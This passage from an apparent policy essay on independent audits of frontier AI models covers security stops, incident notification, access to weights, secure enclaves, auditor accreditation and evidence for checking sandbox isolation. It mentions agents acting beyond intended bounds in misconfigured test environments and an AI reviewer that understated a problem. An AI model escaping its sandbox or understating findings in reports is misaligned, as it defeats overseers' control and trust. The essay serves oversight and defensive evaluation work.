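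A developer that can stop an audit for security reasons could abuse that power if it dislikes the early results. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can already substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use private information, usually under contracts that the public rarely sees. They recommend standard terms that would prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. A simple protection is to agree that a security stop pauses the work without cancelling it, and that the evaluator may disclose the stop publicly.

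Notification also varied widely in the summer's incidents. AISI discovered its agents' activity on 28 July and told OpenAI six days later. A developer might want a brief first notice within 24 hours, even if the evaluator doesn't yet know the cause, followed by a fuller account. The duty to notify should cover near misses, which NIST, NSA and CISA define as events that presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident. It should also cover incidents with other companies' models in the same environment. Several developers' models ran in Irregular's misconfigured environment, so a problem with one model was an urgent warning about the others. The evaluator would need each developer's permission to share such a warning, and that permission is much easier to get before anything goes wrong.

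The evaluator in the invented audit has no agreement with the developer, because anyone can download an open-weight model. They can still write down the same terms before starting and give them to whoever commissioned the audit. Otherwise they might decide what counts as out of bounds only after seeing what the agent did.

### Deep access and the developer's secrets

A developer has its own reasons to judge an evaluator's security. Someone who steals a leading model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. An auditor may also learn about training methods or unreleased products.

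Auditors need some of this information. Brundage and colleagues propose giving them deep but secure access to model internals, training processes, records of how the company uses its computing power, governance documents and staff. How much access they get would depend on the scope of the audit and which of four assurance levels it aims for. Brundage and colleagues describe the first level as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for leading developers generally. The second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art, would require more private information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of risks across the company. Each step up would give auditors more secrets to protect, so an evaluator whose security is adequate for today's audits may need to improve it before attempting the next level.

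Where the weights are kept greatly affects both the security and the independence of an audit. If the developer sends them to the evaluator, the evaluator can choose the software and check the results independently, but a break-in at the evaluator could expose the model, and the developer's files could compromise the evaluator's systems. If the weights stay with the developer, both risks are much smaller, but the developer's own software produces the evidence. The developer may also be able to record the evaluator's questions and train a later model on them.

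Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which only part of the audit team sees certain confidential information, on the company's premises and under a restrictive nondisclosure agreement. METR's on-site inquiry at OpenAI produced useful findings, but working on site didn't give the investigators control over the evidence or the final report.

A secure enclave could protect both sides without a visit, because it hides the weights from the auditor and the test questions from the developer. Cost is a serious obstacle, at least with the hardware in Schnabl and colleagues' prototype. If agents wrote a million tokens on each of 100 tasks, generating those tokens at the prototype's prices would cost about $5,800 in the enclave and $120 on an ordinary graphics processor, even for a small model with 8 billion weights. Enclaves therefore seem better suited to short question-and-answer tests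 for now. An interpretability study would be harder still, since researchers usually want to explore a model's activations freely, and the enclave would have to release some activations without revealing too much about the weights.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise or analyse information that is too sensitive to share directly. An auditor could learn, for example, how often a behaviour appeared in private training data without reading the data. But the auditor would have to trust the model that wrote the summary, which could understate a problem, as an AI reviewer did in METR's inquiry. The auditor could check the model's work by planting examples in the data in advance and asking the model to count them.

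Outsiders will probably not get access to some confidential details. The Frontier Model Forum says an outsider may be unable to reproduce a developer's test exactly if doing so would reveal sensitive techniques or require infrastructure that the company can't share securely. In that case, the published report should identify which findings rely only on the developer's own account.

Each developer currently has to investigate each evaluator's security itself. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditors, overseen by a body that could withdraw accreditation. Auditors who follow established best practice would also get some legal protection for work done in good faith. If accreditation included testing an evaluator's isolation, a small company or a customer could rely on the result instead of repeating the tests. The tests would have to cover live systems, because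 a review of written policies could miss another misconfigured network.

### Evidence to ask for

A reader who wants to check the isolation of a particular audit can ask for six things:

| Evidence | What it would establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A list of the machines, what each could contact, and the firewall rules | Whether the intended design was sound | Whether those rules were on during every run |
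| The results of attempts to get out of the sandbox, made with the settings of the real test | That the routes the evaluator tried were closed | Whether a capable agent could find another |
| The sandbox's type and software version for each run | Whether a hypervisor separated the agent from the host, and which known flaws applied | Whether there were flaws that nobody had discovered |
| Firewall logs for the dates of the audit | Which connections passed through the firewall or failed to | Traffic by another route, such as a provider's web search |
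| The record of a practice emergency, with times | That someone had the authority and the means to stop a run | Whether they would notice a real incident |
| A list of incidents and near misses, with the fixes | What the evaluator has detected and how it responded | Anything the evaluator missed, especially if the list is empty |

An evaluator may reasonably refuse to publish some of this, since detailed firewall rules could help an attacker. It can still show the withheld material to a regulator or developer in confidence, or let another evaluator inspect it and publish a conclusion. All of the evidence should be dated, because results may no longer apply once the settings change.

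If there is time for only one request, the attempts to get out of the sandbox are the best choice. They take less than a day, and one attempt to open an outside website would have revealed that Irregular's tests, which were supposed to be offline, had internet access.
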